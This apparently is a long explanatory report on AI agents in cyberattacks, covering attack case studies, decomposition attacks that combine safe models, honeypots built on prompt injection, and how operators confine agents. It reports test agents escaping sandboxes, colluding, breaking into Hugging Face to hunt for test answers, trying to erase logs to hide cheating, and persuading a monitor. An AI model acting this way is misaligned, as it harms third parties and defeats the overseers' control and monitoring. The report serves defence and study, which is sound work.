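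However, every target was on a private practice network, some of them apparently in a public training lab. Clark accepts that the tool's purpose is unclear and that its developer might intend it for lawful testing, although using someone else's server without permission is still theft. The case shows that somebody is trying to build such an agent, but not that the agent works or that the requested 4-billion-parameter model did its part well.

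Symantec, another security company, found a more openly criminal tool that also runs on other people's models. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* describes how Symantec caught it with a honeypot, a decoy that records what attackers do. The decoy looked like an unprotected AI service, and the tool sent it full instructions to look for targets, break into websites, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency for the attacker. The model could take up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval.

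The instructions came with about 74 tools, but the number of tools is a poor measure of the agent's ability. The decoy never carried out the instructions, and Symantec reported no victim. An agent that borrows whatever model it finds may get one that cannot use so many tools. Three of the models McGrath tried could not reliably call even two, and descriptions of 74 tools would take up much more of a small model's context window than descriptions of two. Whether this agent works probably depends on which server it finds.

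Two easily confused cases from 2025 involve small models more directly. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported LAMEHUG, malware that attackers had emailed to Ukrainian government bodies. It sent fixed task descriptions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and ran the commands the model wrote in reply, which gathered information about the computer and copied documents. The attackers reached the model through the hosted service of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models, so the malware did not contain the model. The model did not choose the targets or the plan.

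In August 2025, the security company ESET announced PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware. Researchers at New York University then identified it as their own prototype. PromptLock used GPT-OSS-20b to write the scripts that searched, copied and encrypted files. It shows what a small model can contribute to ransomware under research conditions, but it should not be counted as a real attack.

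| Case | Model | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, hosted | Real attacks, in which the model wrote individual commands |
| PromptLock, 2025 | GPT-OSS-20b | Research prototype |
| Claude Code campaign, 2025 | Claude, hosted | Break-ins at a few of about 30 organisations |
| Hermes Agent session, May 2026 | DeepSeek, hosted | No break-in |
| Tool that Sysdig observed, June 2026 | Several, including models of 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters | Practice targets only |
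| Tool that Symantec caught, 2026 | Whichever model an exposed server offers | No known victim |
| Website campaign, September 2026 | DeepSeek and Claude Code | About 100 breaches in over 1,200 attempts |
| Swiss attacks, November 2026 | Not public | Four successes in five attacks |

No small model is known to have carried out a complete attack on a real victim in any of these cases. Attackers may have little reason to use one while a larger hosted model costs about $4 per target. But attacks that use small models are also harder to identify. Anthropic could investigate the 2025 campaign because the attackers used its service. An attacker who runs a small model on a private computer leaves no such record with a provider, so investigators see only what the agent does to its victims. Sysdig had this problem in May 2026 with an agent that went from one software flaw to an internal database in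 four moves. Sysdig never saw the agent's model, which ran somewhere else.

### Why the known cases are not a fair sample

Many cases come to light because an attacker made a mistake. Unit 42 could study the Hermes operation because the agent, following an order sent through Telegram, started a file server in the attacker's home folder, which exposed the keys, scripts, target lists and logs. The tools that Sysdig and Symantec studied sent their full instructions to servers that security companies were watching. A more careful attacker would have avoided these mistakes, so the published cases probably overrepresent careless operators relative to skilled ones.

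Failed attacks are also less likely to become known than successful ones. Suppose agents attack 100 organisations and get into four. If all four victims notice and report it, but only one of the other 96 does, the authorities will know of five attacks with an apparent success rate of 80%, when the true rate is 4%. These figures are invented, but they match the Swiss count, so we can learn little from that count about an organisation's chance of withstanding an attack.

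Some AI attacks may never be counted as AI attacks. Italpress reports CSIRT Italia's warning that single actions, such as opening a database or using a valid password, can look normal, and that defenders have to examine the whole sequence. Even a defender who notices an intrusion may not be able to tell whether it was carried out by an agent or by a person with good scripts. Attackers also use AI for more than fully autonomous attacks. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes people using it to write malware, search for software flaws and expand criminal operations.

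Some autonomous attacks have no criminal behind them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an OpenAI test. A count of incidents that includes this attack covers containment failures as well as crime.

Most of the companies that publish these cases sell something related to them. Unit 42's article lists Palo Alto Networks products that protect against the flaws it describes, and Sysdig sells software for detecting attacks. Anthropic used its report to argue that defenders need AI too. Logs and counts, which others can check, therefore deserve more weight than words such as "first" or "end-to-end", though a commercial interest doesn't make the findings false. Government agencies have less to sell, but so far they have published few details about individual attacks.

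Counting attack tools does not measure how many attacks take place. IlSoftware.it, citing the Swiss authorities, reports that the number of AI attack tools reachable on the internet has nearly doubled since October 2026. According to TechRadar, the internet-scanning company Censys found about 1,500 installations of ARTEX, and roughly 10% of them also ran at least one program common in cyberattacks. The other 90% might belong to lawful testers or to attackers who keep such programs on separate machines. An installation may also be unused, or someone may be using it to attack thousands of targets.

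Honeypots come closer to measuring attempts, because they record every visitor, not just the successful ones. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) set up decoy servers at ten internet addresses and planted instructions in them, a technique called prompt injection, to tell language models from ordinary attack programs, which ignore such instructions. A person might also follow the instructions, so the researchers measured response times too and treated answers within about 1.7 seconds as a sign of a machine.

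In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible AI agents, or about one per million attempts. At least one of the eight was probably a person, because the replies often took more than ten seconds. By December 2025, the honeypot's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 possible agents. Only three of the 14 also passed the timing test. The 14 detections came from seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate attackers.

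These counts are out of date because they end seven months before the release of ARTEX, and they cover only one kind of remote login service. The method also misses an agent that ignores the planted instructions. Clark's captured tool instructs its model to treat everything from a target as data and never as instructions, so this honeypot might well have recorded it as an ordinary program. A model that reasons at length before each step could fail the timing test and be mistaken for a person. Symantec's decoy logged more than 127,000 requests in 2026, but most were searches for exposed models, attempts to use stolen keys and similar probes, so the total can't serve as an updated count of attacking agents.

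## Find which parts can be controlled, and why removing one is seldom enough

The agent that Unit 42 studied combined parts from several suppliers, some of which could have withdrawn the parts they supplied. Whether that would have stopped the operation depends on how easily the attacker could have replaced the missing part, and this attacker was already using Codex as well.

### What each party can withdraw

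| Part | Who controls it | Can they withdraw it? | Is there a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The developer until release, then anyone with a copy | No, though download sites can remove their copies | Many other models, few of them equally strong |
| Hosted model service | The provider | Yes, for one account or for everyone | Other providers and open-weight models |
| Scaffold | Whoever runs it | Rarely, because copies are easy to keep | General coding agents, or a short new program |
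| Scanners and public exploit code | The authors and the sites that host them | Only from those sites | Many scanners, but sometimes few exploits for a given flaw |
| Computers | Their owners or rental companies | Yes if rented, rarely if the attacker owns them | Many for a small model, few for a very large one |
| Network routes | Internet providers and the networks at each end | Yes, one route at a time | Usually another route, unless the target is offline |
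| Credentials | The organisation that issued them | Yes, by cancelling them | Other stolen credentials, or a flaw that needs no login |
| Target | Its owner | The owner can repair or disconnect it | None if the attacker wants that target, thousands if any will do |

A hosted model is the easiest part to withdraw. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and full access did not return until July. One of the company's objections was that other public models had comparable capabilities. It had a commercial reason to argue this, but if it was right, the order cut off every lawful customer and did little to limit attackers.

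Nobody can do the same with open weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that users increasingly make their own modified versions. Most of those models would be useless for an attack, so the figure greatly overstates how many an attacker could use, but it shows why removing one model from one site achieves little.

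How well controls on computing power work depends on the size of the model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that companies that rent out computing power can detect when AI developers break rules. But *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) expects this kind of oversight to work for large deployments, which stand out because they use so many resources, and a small model on one rented processor uses too few to be noticed this way. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers it fairly simple to shut down a system confined to data centres, but much harder once it has spread to personal computers.

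### Why modular systems are hard to contain

The argument starts from the claim that no part is harmful alone. Suppose one agent can read a confidential file but cannot send messages, and another can send messages but cannot read the file. Each passes a safety check, but together they can leak the file. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves the general point using two permitted capabilities and a forbidden one that requires both. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades.

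Spera also examined 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used several tools, and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more earlier results at once. This suggests such dependencies are common, but not that they are usually dangerous. Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on a method for checking combinations. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about skills, which are packages that give an agent new abilities. Skills that are safe individually can be unsafe together, although every skill in a safe combination must itself be safe.

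The claim is truer of some parts than others. A person can run published exploit code against a vulnerable server without any model, so that code needs very little added to it to do harm, much less than a scanner needs.

Most parts also have lawful uses, so withdrawing them would harm lawful users too. *CyberDualEval* (2026) reports that frontier agents refused to help Hugging Face with critical defensive work while it was responding to an attack, so it switched to open-weight models that it ran itself. The same study tested ten models and found that those that refused risky requests most consistently also refused too many safe ones. Attackers whom a provider turns away can also switch to open-weight models.

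Different parties own the parts of the system, so no single decision shuts it down. Perez concludes that an agent's developer, the organisation that deploys it and the company that runs its computers can each stop part of it, but none can stop all of it. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could in principle have stopped an agent, they usually lacked the technical means rather than the legal authority. Few of these incidents may have been cyberattacks, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about agents that carry out attacks.

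No owner sees the whole operation, either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the people OpenAI banned increasingly appeared to use several models. Some of them used ChatGPT to refine phishing software that they wanted to run on DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). OpenAI could see the preparation but not the result. This point is weaker when companies share information. Axios also reports that OpenAI recognised an actor in one of Anthropic's threat reports as one it had already disrupted, so together the two companies knew more than either did alone.

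### Nine suppliers refuse and one does not

Removing one part is seldom enough mainly because attackers can switch to substitutes, so a block works only if it covers every substitute the attacker can use. Suppose ten companies offer equally good models and nine refuse to serve an attacker. Once the attacker finds the tenth, the nine refusals have not reduced what the attacker can do.

Even if all ten companies try to refuse the attacker, small error rates can make it likely that at least one will fail. If each company independently refuses 90% of the time, all ten refuse only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Each would have to refuse 99% of the time for all ten to refuse about 90% of the time.

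The nine refusals still have some value because the attacker has to search for the company that doesn't refuse. An attacker who tries the companies in random order meets 4.5 refusals on average before finding it. If each refusal has a 20% chance of leading to a report that someone acts on, the chance of at least one such report is about 55%. That benefit disappears once attackers tell each other which company to use.

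The example also leaves out an advantage for the defender, who can stop an attack by completely closing off any one of the parts it needs. Suppose an attack needs a model, a computer and a password, each with ten possible suppliers. If nine suppliers of each refuse, the attack can still go ahead despite 27 refusals. But ten refusals are enough to stop it if they come from all ten password suppliers. The best part to control is therefore the one with the fewest usable substitutes, which may not be the one that looks most dangerous.

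Economists use the word chokepoint for a place where a few suppliers control the flow. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, looks for chokepoints by summing the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares, so ten equal suppliers score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. Cloud computing and the use of AI models score below 1,800, the level above which US agencies consider a market highly concentrated. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000.

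This measure helps little in containing an attack. A supplier with 1% of the market barely affects the score, but that supplier may be all an attacker needs. The strongest chokepoints are also the furthest from a running agent. Whoever controls the machines that print chips can limit how many processors exist in a few years, but cannot switch off one an attacker already owns.

In an attack on a particular network, the parts with the fewest substitutes mostly belong to the network's owner. The owner issues every valid credential, controls the connections into the network and can repair its flaws. Attackers can steal credentials or find a flaw that needs none, but they cannot get access to that network from another supplier.

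### Models that are safe separately

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that substitution also works within a single task. They reasoned that many harmful tasks combine difficult but innocent steps with easy but harmful ones. A strong model that refuses harmful requests can do the difficult steps and a weak model that refuses little can do the rest, so neither has to break its rules or exceed its abilities.

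In one experiment, models were given 300 tasks that each required writing a working program with a deliberate security weakness. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly all of them and scored 0%. Llama 2 70B mostly lacked the skill and scored about 3% at best. Together they succeeded on 43%. Splitting the tasks and giving all the pieces to one model did not produce this gain, so it came from combining the models.

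The 43% is the largest gain in the experiment. Llama 2 13B reached only 4% with the same strong model. Mistral 7B rose from 24% to 50%, but it was already unsafe if it could complete 24% of the harmful tasks. The researchers used GPT-4 to judge all the answers, though not to write any of the tasks, and did not check its verdicts with security professionals. The result is good evidence that separate tests can miss a danger, but it covers short pieces of code, not attacks on a working system.

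Success generally rose when either model improved. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later reported a similar pattern within two model families, where larger models tended to give answers that were more useful once combined. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) used 50 harmful multiple-choice questions about biology. GPT-5 answered about 1% correctly when asked directly, mostly because it refused. A 7-billion-parameter model with help from GPT-5 got 45% right, although some of those answers must have been lucky guesses.

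An attacker can also train another model on a strong model's answers, and closing the attacker's account afterwards would not undo that training. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model on a protected model's harmless answers about chemistry, and closed about 40% of the gap between the two models on harmful tasks.

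The closest test of small attacking models is Microsoft's *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), in which four small models with their refusals removed could ask a hosted model for technical help. The small model did not share the overall goal with the hosted model and did all the work on the target. The researchers counted only tasks that the small model had failed three times without help, and that the hosted model could solve but refused under a strict instruction. The table shows how many of these tasks the small model solved with help in up to three attempts.

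| Small model | Cybench, help from GPT-5.5 | Cybench, help from Claude Opus 4.8 | Real software, help from GPT-5.5 | Real software, help from Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |

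Help made much less difference on real software, where the model had to build a complete working attack. Gemma-4-31B solved 14 of the 43 tasks alone and three more with GPT-5.5's help. To benefit from help, a small model has to ask useful questions and be able to use the answers. Muse-Glimmer-30B is almost the same size as Gemma but gained nothing. On one task, it asked Claude Opus 4.8 for help 66 times over three attempts, often about files that only Muse-Glimmer could open.

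Some of the gains may come just from trying again. A model with a 20% chance per attempt fails three times in a row about half the time, and then has about a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three more attempts. The refusals were also partly artificial, because the hosted models refused these tasks only after the researchers added the strict instruction. With only their provider's normal safeguards, they had solved all of them directly. The experiment shows that a stricter refusal policy would not fully block attackers, but an attacker facing the normal safeguards might not have needed a second model for these tasks.

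Providers can respond by looking at a customer's requests together instead of one at a time. But Sun, Zhao and colleagues prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) that a provider cannot always tell from its request records alone who combines the answers. Such monitoring therefore also needs reliable identification or a cost for opening new accounts.

### When removing a part does help

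A substitute may be much worse than the part it replaces. Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, tested the open-weight model Apertus 1.5 and found it significantly less useful for attacks than other common open-weight models. The model also failed to follow required output formats reliably enough for automated attacks (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026). Even the strongest open-weight models can fall short on hard tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of writing attacks for 41 browser flaws, ahead of the previous best open-weight model at 24% but well behind closed models.

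Losing access to the best hosted models hinders an attacker who needs to exploit difficult new flaws much more than one looking for default passwords and old software. Qwen3.6-27B could already break into the easy servers in Palisade's tests, so the second attacker doesn't need a better model.

Having to use a weaker substitute hinders an attacker most in a long attack, where small failures add up. This protects an organisation from someone who has only a small model and needs to get through several layers of its network, but it offers little protection against someone who tries a short attack on a thousand websites. Skilled criminals can also do the hardest steps themselves, and a state agency can afford the processors to run Kimi K3 privately.

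Dividing a system into parts also creates places to check it, because the parts have to exchange requests. An organisation that runs its own agent controls all of these exchanges, so a modular design is mostly an advantage, provided the organisation also tests the assembled system.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no check can predict, for every possible agent, whether it will run a program with a given dangerous behaviour. The proof does not show how often a good check fails on ordinary agents. An operator can avoid much of the problem by limiting what a program can reach, which does not require predicting what the program will do.

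Boundaries are much less useful against a stranger who runs the model, scaffold and tools on a private computer, because they control the connections between them. Usually, nobody else can check what the agent does until it reaches the target.

The target's owner can act at that point without knowing which model is attacking. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) proposes that website owners add text to their pages that makes visiting agents stop. The text would stop harmless agents too, so the paper suggests using it only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or account settings. An agent built to ignore instructions from its target, like the tool that Sysdig caught, might not stop.

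Ordinary defences do not depend on the agent's cooperation. When OpenAI's escaped test agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped them without knowing where they came from. OpenAI traced them to its own test four days later. By then, Perez reports, about 700 agents had helped compromise Hugging Face's systems.

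## Confine an agent that you operate

When OpenAI tested its own models in July 2026, it controlled the scaffold, the computers and the network. OpenAI had isolated the agents, restricted their network access and set up alerts, yet the models left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. Both companies later published accounts that show why these measures were not enough.

### What OpenAI's agents breached

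The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it without the filters that protect its public products, to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The agents were looking for the test's answers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that most agents already had the flag they needed. They kept going because a published version of the grader also checked how an agent had obtained the flag. OpenAI's own version did not check this, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

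Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of the worker programs that process datasets for Hugging Face. They took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI, though OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

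OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to a test run that was scanning the internal network, and they advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded a shared service, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They repaired the service, testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

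| Weakness | OpenAI's change |
|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet through a shared service for installing software | Research sandboxes no longer have the service, and outside connections go only to approved destinations |
| Agents broke out of their containers | High-risk code has to run in virtual machines, with separate network controls at two levels |
| Many test runs used the same credential | New runs no longer receive it |
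| Nobody monitored the models' written reasoning in these tests | Monitors now read it in every test and reinforcement learning run that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Responders let a suspicious run continue | After a severe alert, responders have to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |

OpenAI also paused some of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, so the company changed its alerts so that they reach a responder within minutes on any day.

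OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from this incident, so the result is much better evidence that they would catch a repeat than that they would catch a different kind of escape.

### Anthropic's incidents and the Commission's plan

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models attacked real organisations. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the test environments, left the environments connected to the internet. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the Claude models did not have to break out of their test environments.

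Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems installed it in the hour or so before it was removed. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. By the time of the announcement, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

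Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but revised that view after restarting the models from various points in the records. Mythos 5 continued its attack when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it went on attacking in most of the reruns. An operator therefore can't count on a model's judgement to make up for an open network.

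Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. Reuters reports a similar problem at OpenAI, where a misconfiguration by Irregular, the same supplier, let agents connect to the internet.

These incidents drew the attention of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 companies by 1 September. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the two firms' answers to its questions. Fines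 can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official interpreted the exemption more narrowly in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, a developer could lose the exemption if its sandbox fails.

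### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The principle of least privilege, which long predates language models, helps explain what went wrong at OpenAI. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and every user should have only the privileges needed for the job. An agent that tests a web shop has to send requests to the shop, but it doesn't need to read the company's email. Least privilege limits the damage from both malicious instructions and ordinary mistakes.

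The same paper advises designers to share as few mechanisms as possible between users, because each shared mechanism is a possible path from one user to another. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but they all installed software through the same service and left messages for one another there.

The second idea comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder that held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A customer told the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file, and it overwrote the records. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler used its own permission to carry out the request.

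OpenAI's software service was in much the same position as the compiler. It could reach the internet to fetch software packages, and the agents, which had no internet access themselves, got it to send other requests for them. An operator therefore has to restrict the agent's own privileges and also consider what every service the agent can reach might do on its behalf.

### Set the scope, then build the machine and the network

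*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) compares the two companies' incidents and argues that, before a test begins, operators should settle its scope, the tools, the routes to the internet and who has the authority to pause it.

The operator first needs written permission from the owner of every system the agent may touch. The scope should list what the agent may do and forbid everything else. A list of forbidden systems is quicker to write, but it leaves the agent free to attack any system the author forgot to include. With the stricter list, the agent will miss weaknesses in unlisted machines that a real intruder would use, and someone has to approve each addition.

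The scope should also specify what the agent must do when it gets stuck. Several of the Claude models looked for other targets after failing to reach the one in the exercise, and the model in the January incident broke into other organisations after it had been unable to abort its task. An agent needs a way to report that a task is impossible, and its operator should accept that report as a valid result. However, an agent with this option will sometimes give up on a task it could have solved.

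Stating the scope in the prompt helps but does not enforce that scope. When Anthropic added signs that an attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 carried it out much less often. OpenAI found in preliminary tests that the instructions and scaffold from its public products could cut attacks on infrastructure outside the task more than a hundredfold. That may still not be enough across many runs. If a model attacked such infrastructure in 10% of runs, a hundredfold reduction would leave about 141 attacks in a set of runs as large as the one Anthropic first searched.

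Next, the operator needs an isolated machine. A container separates programs that share the core of one operating system, so a flaw in that core can expose everything on the machine. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which gives an intruder another barrier to cross, but it uses more memory and takes longer to start than a container. A separate physical computer isolates the agent better still, but the operator has to buy and maintain it. The operator should start each run on a clean copy and delete it afterwards so that one agent can't leave anything for the next, although this means repeating the set-up every time.

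The network should be closed by default, with an exception for each address in the scope. After one of OpenAI's agents broke out of its container on 9 July, the company's network rules blocked its first attempt to reach the internet, but it then got out through the software service. That service would have been much safer with a fixed collection of packages and no internet connection, although someone would have had to keep the collection up to date. An agent also needs an open route to the model provider if it uses a hosted model, but not if it uses an open-weight model running inside the closed network.

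Closing the network can also make a task impossible. The first message OpenAI's agents left for one another was a request for a file that the sandbox could not download. The operator should first check that the task can be done with the network closed. The operator should then try to reach an outside address from the agent's machine, both directly and through every service the agent can use, and should not start the run if any attempt succeeds. These checks take little time compared with the test itself, and they would probably have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's tests.

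### Put tools and credentials behind a gateway

A gateway is a program that sits between the scaffold and the tools. It receives each call, compares it with the scope, and runs it only if the rules allow it. How much it can check depends on the tool. If a tool only fetches pages, the gateway can read the address in the request, but a request to a command line may be a whole program, and the address it contacts may become clear only when it runs.

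Narrow tools are easier to control, but someone has to build them, and they can block valid work, as in the task that McGrath discarded. A reasonable compromise is to allow a command line inside the sandbox and require narrow tools for anything that reaches the target. This restriction sacrifices less capability with a small model, which may not use a long list of tools reliably.

The gateway should also hold the credentials. When the model asks to read a database, for example, the gateway checks the request and then adds the password. The model never sees the password, so it can't copy it into a file or pass it to another agent. Each run should have its own credentials, which expire soon after the work should end. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends short-lived credentials for the same reason, and advises defenders to watch what machine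 accounts do.

Short credential lifetimes can interrupt a long test when a renewal fails. The gateway also becomes a valuable target, and it can become a confused deputy if it holds the same powerful credential for every run. It also does not control credentials that an agent finds elsewhere. OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. The scope should require the agent to ask before using any credential it discovers, and the closed network should limit where that credential would work.

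### Check each action before it runs

A person, a fixed rule or another model can check each tool call. People soon tire of the work and approve requests without understanding them. Fixed rules are cheap, and nothing an agent reads or writes can change them, but it is hard to write one that determines whether a test requires opening a customer's records. A model can judge such cases, but it makes mistakes and adds a delay and a fee to every call.

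In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) measured how well models judge whether an agent's tool calls are in scope. They ran agents on 30 security tasks in which the most direct route to the goal went outside the scope. Five professional penetration testers then labelled all 4,897 tool calls from 100 runs, and by majority vote 7.7% were out of scope. Eight models judged the same calls, each with five different amounts of context.

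Seven of the eight models caught almost no violations when they saw only a general policy that was the same for every task. When they also saw the user's request, which stated the scope, they caught between 60% and 94%. A general instruction to behave responsibly therefore gives a checking model very little basis for identifying violations. Fixed rules can still be useful, because an operator can write the permitted addresses for each task into the gateway.

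Caldwell and colleagues recommend GLM-5.2 for its balance of cost and accuracy. Given the request and the agent's earlier calls, it caught 87% of violations, but half of the calls it blocked were valid. The testers disagreed about 11.9% of the calls, so some of these errors reflect ambiguity about the scope.

Valid calls usually far outnumber violations, so a check with even a low error rate can block many valid calls. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, of which 10 are out of scope. A check that catches 90% of violations and wrongly blocks 2% of valid calls lets one violation through and stops about 20 valid calls (0.02 × 990 ≈ 20). The 2% is hypothetical and optimistic, since GLM-5.2 wrongly blocked about 7% of valid calls in ScopeJudge. The table applies the measured error rates to the same 1,000 calls.

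| Check | Violations let through, of 10 | Valid calls blocked, of 990 | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1 | about 20 | not applicable |
| GLM-5.2, with the request and earlier calls | 1.3 | about 70 | $3.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with the request | 0.6 | about 120 | $4.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with the request | 2.0 | about 100 | $0.77 |

The fees are small compared with the cost of a person's time to review blocked calls. At two minutes per call, the review would take about an hour for the invented example and more than four hours for Claude Opus 4.8. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in the last row, runs on one processor, so it is an option for anyone who wants to keep the whole system on their own hardware. But it lets through about three times as many violations as Claude Opus 4.8.

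An agent can also rewrite a blocked call and try again. A check that catches 90% of violations will probably miss at least one of ten independent attempts, so the gateway should pause the run after a few rejections. The pause will sometimes interrupt harmless work, because many rejections are mistakes.

ScopeJudge ran each combination of model and context only once and didn't test agents that try to deceive the check. Deception is a concern because an agent's reasoning can persuade another model. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced it that the internet was simulated. In Irregular's experiments, one agent persuaded another to drop its objection. It is safer to show the checking model the request and the proposed call without the agent's explanation, even though some valid calls will then look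 suspicious.

An agent can also do damage without leaving its scope. In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Ho ran a pilot study at Stanford in which four models each had 30 minutes to test a simulated business website and a simulated water-treatment plant. Every service on each target was in scope, so checking addresses alone would have stopped nothing. An automatic monitor recorded every 20 seconds whether the target still worked and whether the plant's chemical levels were safe.

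| Model | Flaws found, of 21 | Website checks passed | Plant checks passed | Exposures of personal records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 15 | 65% | 17% | 4,659 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 10 | 100% | 100% | 21,619 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The two models that found the most flaws also did the most harm. The other two may have done no harm only because they never got far enough to cause any. Each model had one run per target, which is too few to rank them. The exposure figures also count the same record each time an agent opened it.

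An operator can write gateway rules to guard against these harms. The gateway could return only a few database rows, which is usually enough to prove a flaw, and limit how many requests the agent sends per minute. For a plant, it could let the agent read settings but not change them. These rules will hide some flaws, including any that an agent can only demonstrate by changing something.

### Limit the run, keep logs and test the stop

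Long runs give an agent more chances to stray from its task. OpenAI found that a model could become more likely to join the other agents' message exchange the more it reasoned. Anthropic's incidents came from runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours. Limiting time and spending reduces this risk, but it also makes a test underestimate what the agent can do. The operator can start with low limits and raise them after someone has read the record so far.

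A spending limit does little to restrain a small model running on the operator's own hardware, because the operator pays no fee per token. The operator should instead limit the agent's running time, its tool calls and the amount of data it can send.

Logs should record every tool call, network connection and use of a credential, and should be kept on a machine that the agent can't write to. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from an automatic grader. None of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its monitors used. Complete logs take up storage, and they need protection because they may contain passwords or personal data.

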